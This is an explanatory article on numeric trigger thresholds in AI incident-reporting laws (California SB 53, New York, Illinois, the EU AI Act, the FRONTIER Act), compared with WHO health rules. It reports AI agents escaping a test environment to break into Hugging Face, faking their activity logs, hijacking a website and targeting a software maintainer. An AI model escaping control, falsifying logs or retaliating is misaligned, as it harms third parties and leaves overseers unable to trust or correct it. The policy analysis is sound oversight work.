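# Numeric trigger thresholds for emergency responses to AI incidents

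## What a trigger threshold is, and the numbers AI laws already use

A trigger threshold is a stated level of a measured quantity at which a legal duty or power takes effect. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading once prices have fallen by a set percentage. In the past few years, lawmakers in the European Union and three US states have put similar thresholds into AI laws, mostly to define when a company that builds advanced AI must report an incident to the authorities. The best-known threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Several AI incidents in 2026 fell outside the reporting rules then in force, and they can now be used to check what these rules measure, where the thresholds are set, and who acts once an event passes them.

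California has the oldest of the American rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. It was signed in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's client alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under one provision, roughly, if a single incident involving a developer's model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage, the developer must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

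### The parts of a rule

That provision has five working parts: a quantity, a level, a time window, someone who judges, and a consequence.

The trigger variable is the quantity compared with the threshold. SB 53 has two, the number of people killed or seriously injured and the dollar value of property damage. Crossing either threshold is enough, but the two quantities are not combined, so an event with 40 serious injuries and $900 million in damage crosses neither. Deaths and serious injuries do count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries make 55 and cross the threshold. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count.

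The level is the number itself, and "more than 50" means that the duty takes effect at the fifty-first victim. An earlier draft used 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A lower level causes more false alarms, in which the trigger fires although no response was needed, while a higher level causes more missed events, in which a response was needed but the trigger didn't fire.

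The time window is the period, or the set of events, over which the harm is added up. In SB 53 the harm must arise "from a single incident", which the statute doesn't define. If copies of one model stole $2 million each from a thousand unrelated victims, the total would be $2 billion, but a developer could still argue that these were a thousand separate incidents, each far below the threshold. An aggregation rule would change that result by requiring related incidents to be added together before the total is compared with the threshold. A model liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, instead adds up harm over a fixed period. It sets thresholds at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, "per event or over any 12-month period". A tolerance limits the rate of an ongoing harm, such as the number of injuries per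 million uses, rather than the harm from a single event. Exceeding that limit is itself the reportable event.

Under SB 53, the developer does the counting and judges whether an event has crossed the threshold, and its report must explain why the incident qualifies. Members of the public can also file reports through a confidential portal hosted by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose not to review the public's. Relying on the developer's count is an obvious weakness, because developers would rather not report. One symptom to watch for is bunching, an excess of reported values just on the favourable side of a threshold, such as a run of losses all reported at $950 million.

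The developer only has to file a short statement with the date, the reasons and a plain description, and say whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The Office reviews the statement and may pass it to the Governor, the Legislature or the federal government. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section doesn't cover them.

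*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes a whole reporting system, not just the trigger covered by the five parts above. Drawing on a literature review, it sets out seven dimensions: the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, the level of risk materialization, enforcement, the anonymity of reporters, and what happens after a report. None of these is specifically a number. The paper also treats as incidents events that "did or could have caused harm", which includes near misses, and a rule that counts victims would not register those.

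### Thresholds that do other jobs

SB 53 contains two more numbers that newcomers often confuse with the 50 and the $1 billion. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a large developer is one with more than $500 million in revenue. These are scope thresholds, which determine which models and companies the law covers, whether or not anything has gone wrong. If a company had only ever trained smaller models and one of them caused 500 deaths, the company would not have to report it to California. The law encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models but does not require it.

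A severity scale sorts events into ordered grades, as magnitude does for earthquakes. It becomes part of a trigger only when a rule attaches a duty to one of the grades.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Ability is measured by testing the model, so the threshold can trigger safeguards before anyone gets hurt, provided the tests find the ability. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developers promise that as a model approaches such a threshold, they will protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against more capable thieves and restrict misuse after release. The policies also set conditions for halting development or deployment if these measures are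 not enough. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they define such thresholds, and METR's *Frontier AI Regulations* notes that the commitments in a framework are legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Trigger thresholds differ in what they set off. A reporting trigger obliges someone to notify an authority. An intervention trigger obliges or allows an authority to act, for example by ordering a shutdown, and it needs a stand-down rule that sets when the emergency measure ends. The incident provisions in California, New York and Illinois are all reporting triggers. The agencies read the reports, may pass them on, and publish anonymized yearly summaries. Those provisions give them no power to stop a model, though proposals for shutdown powers exist. A needless report takes some staff time, while a needless shutdown could do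 far more harm, so there is little reason for both kinds of trigger to use the same number.

### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 arrives at the number 50 by way of two definitions, and the detour matters. "Catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of these things:

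- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Reaching the number is therefore not enough to meet the definition. Sixty deaths from a chatbot's wrong advice about drug doses would probably not qualify, because the model would have done nothing on the list. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form, and from lawful federal government activity.

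The reportable event is the "critical safety incident", which the California Legislature defined as any of the following:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out), if this leads to death or bodily injury;
2. harm that follows from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk;
3. loss of control over a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
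4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The threshold of 50 victims applies only to harm from a catastrophic risk. For tampering with weights and for loss of control, one death or bodily injury is enough, and the injury need not be serious. Deception requires no victims, but it must show a greater risk of an event above the 50-victim threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis from the week the bill passed, summarizes catastrophic risks as those that "would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". That summary omits serious injuries, and anyone who takes it for the reporting rule would also miss three of the four kinds of incident.

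The rules on weights and on loss of control have a threshold of one, but they count only deaths and bodily injuries. If a thief copies a model's weights and sells them, the theft is not a reportable incident unless somebody gets hurt. If a model escapes its developer's control and does $900 million in damage without injuring anyone, that isn't reportable either, because the damage is below the $1 billion threshold. Legislators chose this limit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists, among the changes that responded to the bill's opponents, one that narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The whistleblower part of the same statute is broader. It also counts tampering with weights that leads to property damage, and it covers foundation models (broadly trained, general-purpose models) of any size. This broader version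 helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not widen the duty to report.

The statute also does not settle whether a catastrophic risk has materialized when the harm falls short of the threshold, and the duty to report depends on the answer. Suppose a model gives expert help to someone who releases a pathogen that could have killed thousands, and the outbreak kills 12. On a narrow reading, the risk did not materialize, because it was a risk of more than 50 victims. On a broader reading it did, because the danger was present, came about in part, and caused 12 deaths. The narrow reading seems to fit the word "materialization" better.

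The ordinary deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 15 days from discovery. If the developer finds that the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, it must instead tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This emergency rule has no numeric trigger, but it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have happened first. A model that has escaped control and is about to cause its first death therefore does not trigger the 24-hour deadline, unless its behaviour also meets the test for deception.

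### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois adopted California's definitions almost word for word, including the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds and the four kinds of incident. The amendments that gave the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* its present form became law on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), which describes them as a move towards the Californian model. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's reporting duty begins the same day.

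Both states set a 72-hour deadline, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasts with California's 15 days. When the clock starts may matter as much as how long it runs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) starts it when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours run from that moment or from a determination that an incident has occurred, but the text does not include "whichever comes first". California's clock starts at "discovering" an incident, and the law does not define "discovering".

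Suppose a developer has good grounds on a Monday to believe that its model took part in a lethal cyberattack, and confirms this two weeks later. In Illinois, the developer must report by Thursday of the first week. In New York, it could try to argue that the deadline runs from the later date, though that would defeat the purpose of the earlier one. In California, if discovery means confirmation, the report may arrive 29 days after the first Monday. The reporting lag is the time between a harm and the authority receiving a usable measurement of it, and a statutory deadline limits only the last part of that time.

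The states also differ in who receives the reports. New York's go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. Illinois's go to both the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and the Attorney General. One event could require four reports in three states, including two to Illinois within 72 hours. The 24-hour rule in all three laws could also require a call to the police. New York's maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

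All three laws let a developer follow a designated federal rule instead, if that rule's incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. One federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would be stricter about what counts as an incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four incident triggers require no harm, including unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control.

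### The European Union

The EU AI Act has no number comparable to the 50 or the $1 billion. Its reportable event is a "serious incident", which the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance, quoting the Act, describes as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four outcomes: a person's death or serious harm to a person's health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, but most of the other outcomes depend on the word "serious" rather than a number, and someone has to decide what it means. The Act can therefore cover a wrongful denial of benefits, which no American incident rule would, but it is less clear which incidents qualify.

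Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk AI systems, which are mostly systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or policing and safety parts of regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. The provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach that harms people in several member states. The shorter limits presumably reflect how fast a harm can spread. The first report can be incomplete, so the provider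 doesn't have to wait until it has all the details.

Article 73 is also closer to an intervention trigger than anything in the American laws. It requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification, under the EU's general market surveillance regulation, which provides for recalls of products that pose a serious risk.

It is less clear how soon this will yield many reports. The Act required guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025, but the European Commission opened a consultation on a draft on September 26 of that year (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then amended the Act in July 2026, citing delays in technical standards and national preparations. According to Agent Liability EU (2026), writing before the regulation was adopted,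 the Commission's original proposal would have postponed the core duties for many high-risk systems by sixteen months.

The most capable general-purpose models come under a separate provision, Article 55, which has applied since August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. It requires providers of models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay", but sets no number of days. The article, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, lets providers rely on a code of practice to show compliance, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets specific deadlines. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to a first report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days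 for a death, and 15 days for a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. They also commit to sending updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

The five-day category includes the exfiltration of model weights, whether by a thief or by the model itself, even if nobody is hurt. Such a theft could be reportable in the EU within five days but not reportable in California under SB 53. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make early reporting somewhat easier for a company's lawyers to accept.

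| Rule | Trigger variable | Level | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315: harm from a catastrophic risk | People dead or seriously injured; property damage | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion, single incident | California 15 days; New York and Illinois 72 hours | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois: emergency management agency and Attorney General |
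| Same laws: tampering with weights; loss of control | Deaths and bodily injuries | One | Same | Same |
| Same laws: deception of the developer | The model's conduct | No harm needed, but materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
| Same laws: any of these incidents, if it poses an imminent risk to life | Risk of death or serious physical injury | "Imminent" | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
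| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Infrastructure disruption or widespread infringement; deaths; other listed harms | "Serious and irreversible" for infrastructure; one death; "serious" for other harm to health, property or the environment | 2, 10 and 15 days respectively | National market surveillance authority |
| EU Code of Practice (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Infrastructure disruption; cybersecurity breach; deaths; other listed harms | As in Article 73; "serious" for a cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | AI Office |

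Some of the American numbers will be easier to revise than others. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This review covers only scope thresholds, not the 50 or the $1 billion. New York's office, from 2028, and the Illinois agency, from 2029, will publish yearly reports that can recommend changes to any part of their states' laws. None of the three states' definitions ties the $1 billion to inflation, so that threshold will fall slightly each year in real terms.

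## What to count: harm done, dangerous events or near misses

A trigger can count harm that has already occurred, such as deaths or dollars of damage. It can instead count dangerous events, such as the theft of a model's weights, that the rule names in advance and makes reportable whatever their result. Or it can count near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Dangerous events and near misses differ mostly in who judges the danger and when. Legislators decide beforehand that stolen weights are dangerous, so a developer only has to notice the theft. With a near miss, the developer has to work out case by case what might have happened, which is harder and leaves it more room to reach a conclusion that suits it.

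One incident can fall into more than one category. If a thief copies a model's weights and never uses them, the theft is a dangerous event and arguably a near miss, but it adds nothing to a count of injuries.

California's rule on stolen weights began as a dangerous-event trigger. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required developers to report theft or tampering that could lead to safety risks. A September 5 amendment narrowed this to cases in which someone is hurt or dies, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the outlet that theft matters before anyone is hurt because someone with full control of the weights can train away the model's safeguards. New York's bill then covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a model's escape. The 2026 amendments replaced that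 wording with California's.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models for hacking skill when they escaped the test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in injured nobody, so it shows how far each rule depends on harm.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports on an August 10 legislative hearing about the incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said there that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. It fell short of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, and it also fell short of a much lower threshold. California requires a report when loss of control over a model causes even one bodily injury, and this incident caused none.

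Deception is the hardest category to judge, and the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm. Mission Local reports that an independent investigation by METR found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception only during a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The faked logs would therefore count if the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Snow's conclusion is defensible, but the same facts could support the opposite one.

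The laws in New York and Illinois would probably have given the same result, had they been in force. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, concludes that no AI breakout so far, including similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, has clearly met the state laws' definition. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

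OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the break-in, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the incident probably wasn't reportable, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. They add that Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding. The Act's list of four outcomes doesn't include cyberattacks, so a break-in has to qualify under one of the four, and a judge would have to decide whether a compromised server is "serious harm to property".

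Press accounts also differ on how far the European Commission has gone. Its officials said on July 31 that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU in October as investigating both companies, and Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that the AI Office had opened an investigation. But in early December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The earlier accounts seem to use "investigation" for the information requests the Commission sent in October. As of December 6, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, though it could do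 so in December or January.

The Act's exemption for research activities would also complicate formal proceedings, because both companies' incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but lawyers had already disputed the Act's scope in October, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A rule can therefore fail to cover an event because it happened during testing, not only because it did little harm.

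### A stress test on ten incidents

One case cannot show whether this is a pattern. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, took ten AI incidents and asked of each whether a set of criteria would have brought it to the attention of authorities in other countries. They wrote the criteria themselves, drawing on AI laws and on rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety. An assessor works through eight steps:

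1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's systems, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that the assessor should judge them together?
5. Did harm of a recognized kind occur, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
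6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

All three kinds of trigger variable appear in this list, with different consequences. A dangerous event at step 3 leads straight to escalation, which means countries should coordinate a response. Step 3 resembles the list of diseases that governments must always report to the World Health Organization. Harm leads to escalation only if it is severe and crosses borders. A near miss leads to an alert, a milder outcome in which countries share information or offer support. Everything else is discarded, which means no international response is needed.

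| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the Grok image generator made sexualized images of people without consent, on a mass scale | Escalate |
| A database at the AI agent platform Moltbook lay open to outsiders | Alert |
| ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
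| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot; AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly gave no warning about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-written fake news | Escalate |
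| A pro-Kremlin network seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate |

The near-miss step covers cases such as Moltbook, which a rule that counts only severe harm would miss. Security researchers got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million authentication tokens, the digital keys that let software log in to a service. The actual harm rated only 2 or 3 on the severity scale, but an attacker could have raised it to 4 or 5. The ricin plot was also a near miss, but it didn't count under the framework because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. A rule that includes near misses still requires someone to establish the cause, which is often least clear early on, when a warning would be most useful.

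Gomez and colleagues then used the exercise to examine the laws. They found that triggers often require confirmed harm even when the risk is visible earlier. A developer may see its model give someone expert help with a weapon, or discover that its weights have been stolen, but any resulting harm would happen where the developer can't observe it. They argue for escalation before harm when three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. They found only one trigger in SB 53 that doesn't require confirmed harm, the one for deception. If anything, they understate the problem, because for stolen weights they quote the broader definition from the whistleblower part of the statute.

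Some legal tests cannot be applied to the data developers hold. Under the EU AI Act, an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" counts as a serious incident. To use that as a trigger, a developer would have to list the obligations, decide what infringes each one, and find signs of infringement in its own records. "Serious harm to a person's health" is similarly hard to apply because a chatbot company has transcripts but no medical files. The American numeric thresholds, such as fifty deaths, work better here because deaths can be counted, although the developer may not be the one who can count them.

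The study has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Ten incidents cannot represent every kind of AI risk, and other assessors might have judged them differently. The results show how much the assessments depended on judgement. The espionage campaign triggered immediate escalation, although none of the three conditions in the published summary of that step plainly describes it. The coding agent, which the study classifies as loss of control, received only an alert. The Hugging Face incident happened after the study's cut-off of April 2026. It looks like a clear case of loss of control and should escalate at step 3, but the treatment of the coding agent makes that less certain. There is also no independent set of correct answers, so the study can show where criteria fail but not how often they are right.

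### The argument for counting near misses

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, the research organisation GovAI recommended widening the trigger for mandatory reporting to include near misses. The argument in its policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, rests on several premises, some more secure than others.

The argument for counting near misses begins with the claim that luck often separates a near miss from a disaster. Suppose the OpenAI models had broken into a hospital's systems and shut down equipment that patients needed. The failure inside OpenAI and the lesson about how to contain models under test would have been the same. But California would have required a report in the hospital case, because a patient would have come to harm. The claim seems solid wherever the developer has little control over what an escaped model does next.

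Another premise is that serious harm is too rare to learn from. An authority that hears only about disasters will have few cases to study and will learn of each one too late to prevent it. Other fields accept this reasoning. International aviation rules require the investigation of near misses without assigning blame, and the Basel II banking standards treat near-miss data as an input to risk management, as Gomez and colleagues note. The comparison is imperfect because airliners share common designs and fail in comparable ways, while AI agents may fail in a new way each time. A high threshold has another drawback, which doesn't depend on the analogy. When no reports arrive, the authority can't tell whether nothing has happened or developers are ignoring the law. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if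 anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

The argument also assumes that authorities won't find out some other way. Gomez and colleagues found that, for most types of AI incident, the developer is almost the only one who can see the danger early, and has the least reason to report it. But Hugging Face could detect a break-in on its own servers, and GovAI acknowledges that breached companies, independent researchers and government evaluators revealed some of the recent incidents. If a model escapes and then does nothing visible, though, there is no outside victim to raise the alarm.

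The last premise is that voluntary disclosure is not enough, because the company decides what to disclose and how much. OpenAI did publish the Hugging Face incident and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. But it limited them to an 18-day period starting on June 26, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and the two groups agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Mission Local reports that another incident from May, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website, became public only through Reuters in September.

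If these premises hold, authorities should receive at least some reports of near misses, but the premises don't settle how broad the duty to report should be or how quickly a report should arrive. GovAI recommends that reporting cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and that independent investigators examine the more serious cases, including serious near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to its source, and plan and carry out repairs, with the lessons shared across the industry. GovAI also suggests piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. A near-miss rule probably needs this protection more than a harm rule does, because a company is more likely to get away with hiding a near miss than with hiding 51 deaths.

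### Two proposals for a wider trigger

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company defines such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This is a near-miss trigger because the word "could" covers failed attempts.

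The definition is narrow, however, and may fit the Hugging Face incident too closely. Lawmakers who base a definition on the most recent incident risk being unprepared for a different kind. This definition would not cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside server unless the model also threatened someone else's secrets. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project either, because open-source code isn't confidential, yet GovAI's list of recent incidents includes such a case.

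The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the injury requirement from two of them. Any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights or loss of control over such a model would be reportable. Harm from a catastrophic risk would still depend on the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The bill's six House sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page, lists it as pending in committee since July 23, 2026.

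The deadlines are the same as in Illinois, 72 hours in ordinary cases and 24 hours when lives are at imminent risk, but ordinary reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Failing to report could cost up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. Large developers would also have to send a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred.

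This definition covers dangerous events, but it covers near misses only when they take one of the named forms. If a terrorist got expert help with a pathogen from a model but the release failed, no harm would have resulted and the developer would probably have nothing to report. The Hugging Face incident fits the definition better, as a "loss of control", but the bill doesn't define that term. The bill also limits foundation models, and therefore frontier models, to those "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A developer could argue that a model in internal testing is neither made available nor used in commerce. But the incident report must state whether internal use was involved, which suggests that the sponsors meant to include such cases.

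This wording matters because the bill would displace the state laws. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to report frontier AI incidents, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which no state incident rule provides for.

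### Objections to a wider trigger

More triggers mean more reports, and an agency that receives too many may overlook a serious one. Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns that treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing could produce mechanisms "too broad to be actionable". Counting near misses makes the problem worse, partly because they are hard to define. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which a literal rule could count as one near miss or as 700. If every blocked attempt to leave a test environment also counted, a company that runs tests all day might file reports constantly.

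One answer is to require reports of only the gravest incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal with mandatory reports for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary reports for near misses. That would limit the number of reports, but it would let OpenAI choose whether to report the Hugging Face incident, as California's law already does. Requiring reports for a short list of dangerous events seems a better compromise. Theft of weights and real loss of control ought to be rare, and if they turn out to be common, the authorities have even more reason to know about them.

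The more serious objection is vagueness. "Could have" sets no natural limit, because almost any failure could have caused serious harm under some circumstances. There was also no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, so *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* offers its own, which includes near misses, only as a working definition. With a fine of up to $1 million a day, a cautious company would report every failure, while a less cautious one would decide that nothing serious could have happened.

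Measures other than deaths can also be precise. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial companies, uses measures such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or a financial impact above €100,000. A company can check all of these in its own records. A moderate break-in would meet these thresholds sooner than it would reach a count of 50 victims. But because they still measure effects, an escape that disrupted nothing wouldn't meet them, so a rule meant to cover escapes has to list them as a trigger.

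The remaining objection is that an AI safety law should cover only physical harm. A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that lawmakers did not intend SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. There is a reasonable case for this, since software companies suffer and cause security breaches all the time, an injury is easier to verify than a risk, and an emergency agency should reserve its attention for emergencies. A state can also act without a report. For example, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack.

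But Bonta's investigation followed a voluntary disclosure by OpenAI. Other American rules may not fill the gap. No federal law clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts, and most of the known attacks exposed no personal data, according to Fischer and Presta. Data-breach laws generally apply only when such data is exposed. The point about emergencies is stronger, but it concerns who should receive the report. If Cal OES is the wrong office for reports of break-ins that injured nobody, the legislature could send them elsewhere.

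## Triggers that rest on judgement: public health emergencies

Public health officials have worked with loosely worded triggers since 2007, and researchers have measured how reliably they apply them. The results are relevant to the complaint that a near-miss rule for AI would be too vague to follow. The triggers are in the *International Health Regulations (2005)* of the World Health Organization (WHO), a legally binding agreement that covers almost every country. A government must tell WHO about any event that may amount to an international emergency. The Regulations set no minimum number of cases or deaths for that report or for the emergency declaration that may follow.

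### From a first case to a declaration

A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*. Officials first check a short list of diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). One case of any of these is enough, whatever the circumstances. For everything else, including chemical and radiological accidents, they turn to Annex 2 of the Regulations, which *Global Public Health Security* reduces to four questions:

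1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Under Annex 2, officials judging seriousness must consider whether the number of cases or deaths is large for the place, time or population, but the annex gives no figure for "large". No single figure would suit every city, because forty dengue cases in a week might be ordinary in one and alarming in another.

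The fourth question concerns other governments' reactions rather than harm. A notification can reduce a country's trade and tourism, which may help explain why countries hesitate to report.

After WHO is notified of an event, its Director-General decides whether it is a "public health emergency of international concern". That term means an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Before deciding, the Director-General assesses the event, consults the affected country and seeks non-binding advice from an Emergency Committee, a panel of experts convened for that event.

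A declaration is a weak kind of intervention trigger. It allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which governments may ignore. Its practical value lies elsewhere, in raising money, coordinating countries and speeding up work on tests and treatments, as Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026) argue in *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?*

### The new tier and the Ebola declaration of 2026

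Amendments that took effect on September 19, 2025 added a second, higher grade to the Regulations, called a "pandemic emergency". It applies only to communicable diseases, and only to events that already qualify as ordinary emergencies. The disease must also have spread widely in several countries, exceeded the capacity of their health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require enhanced international action. As with ordinary emergencies, the criteria include no numeric thresholds. The United States rejected the amendments and is not bound by them, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries.

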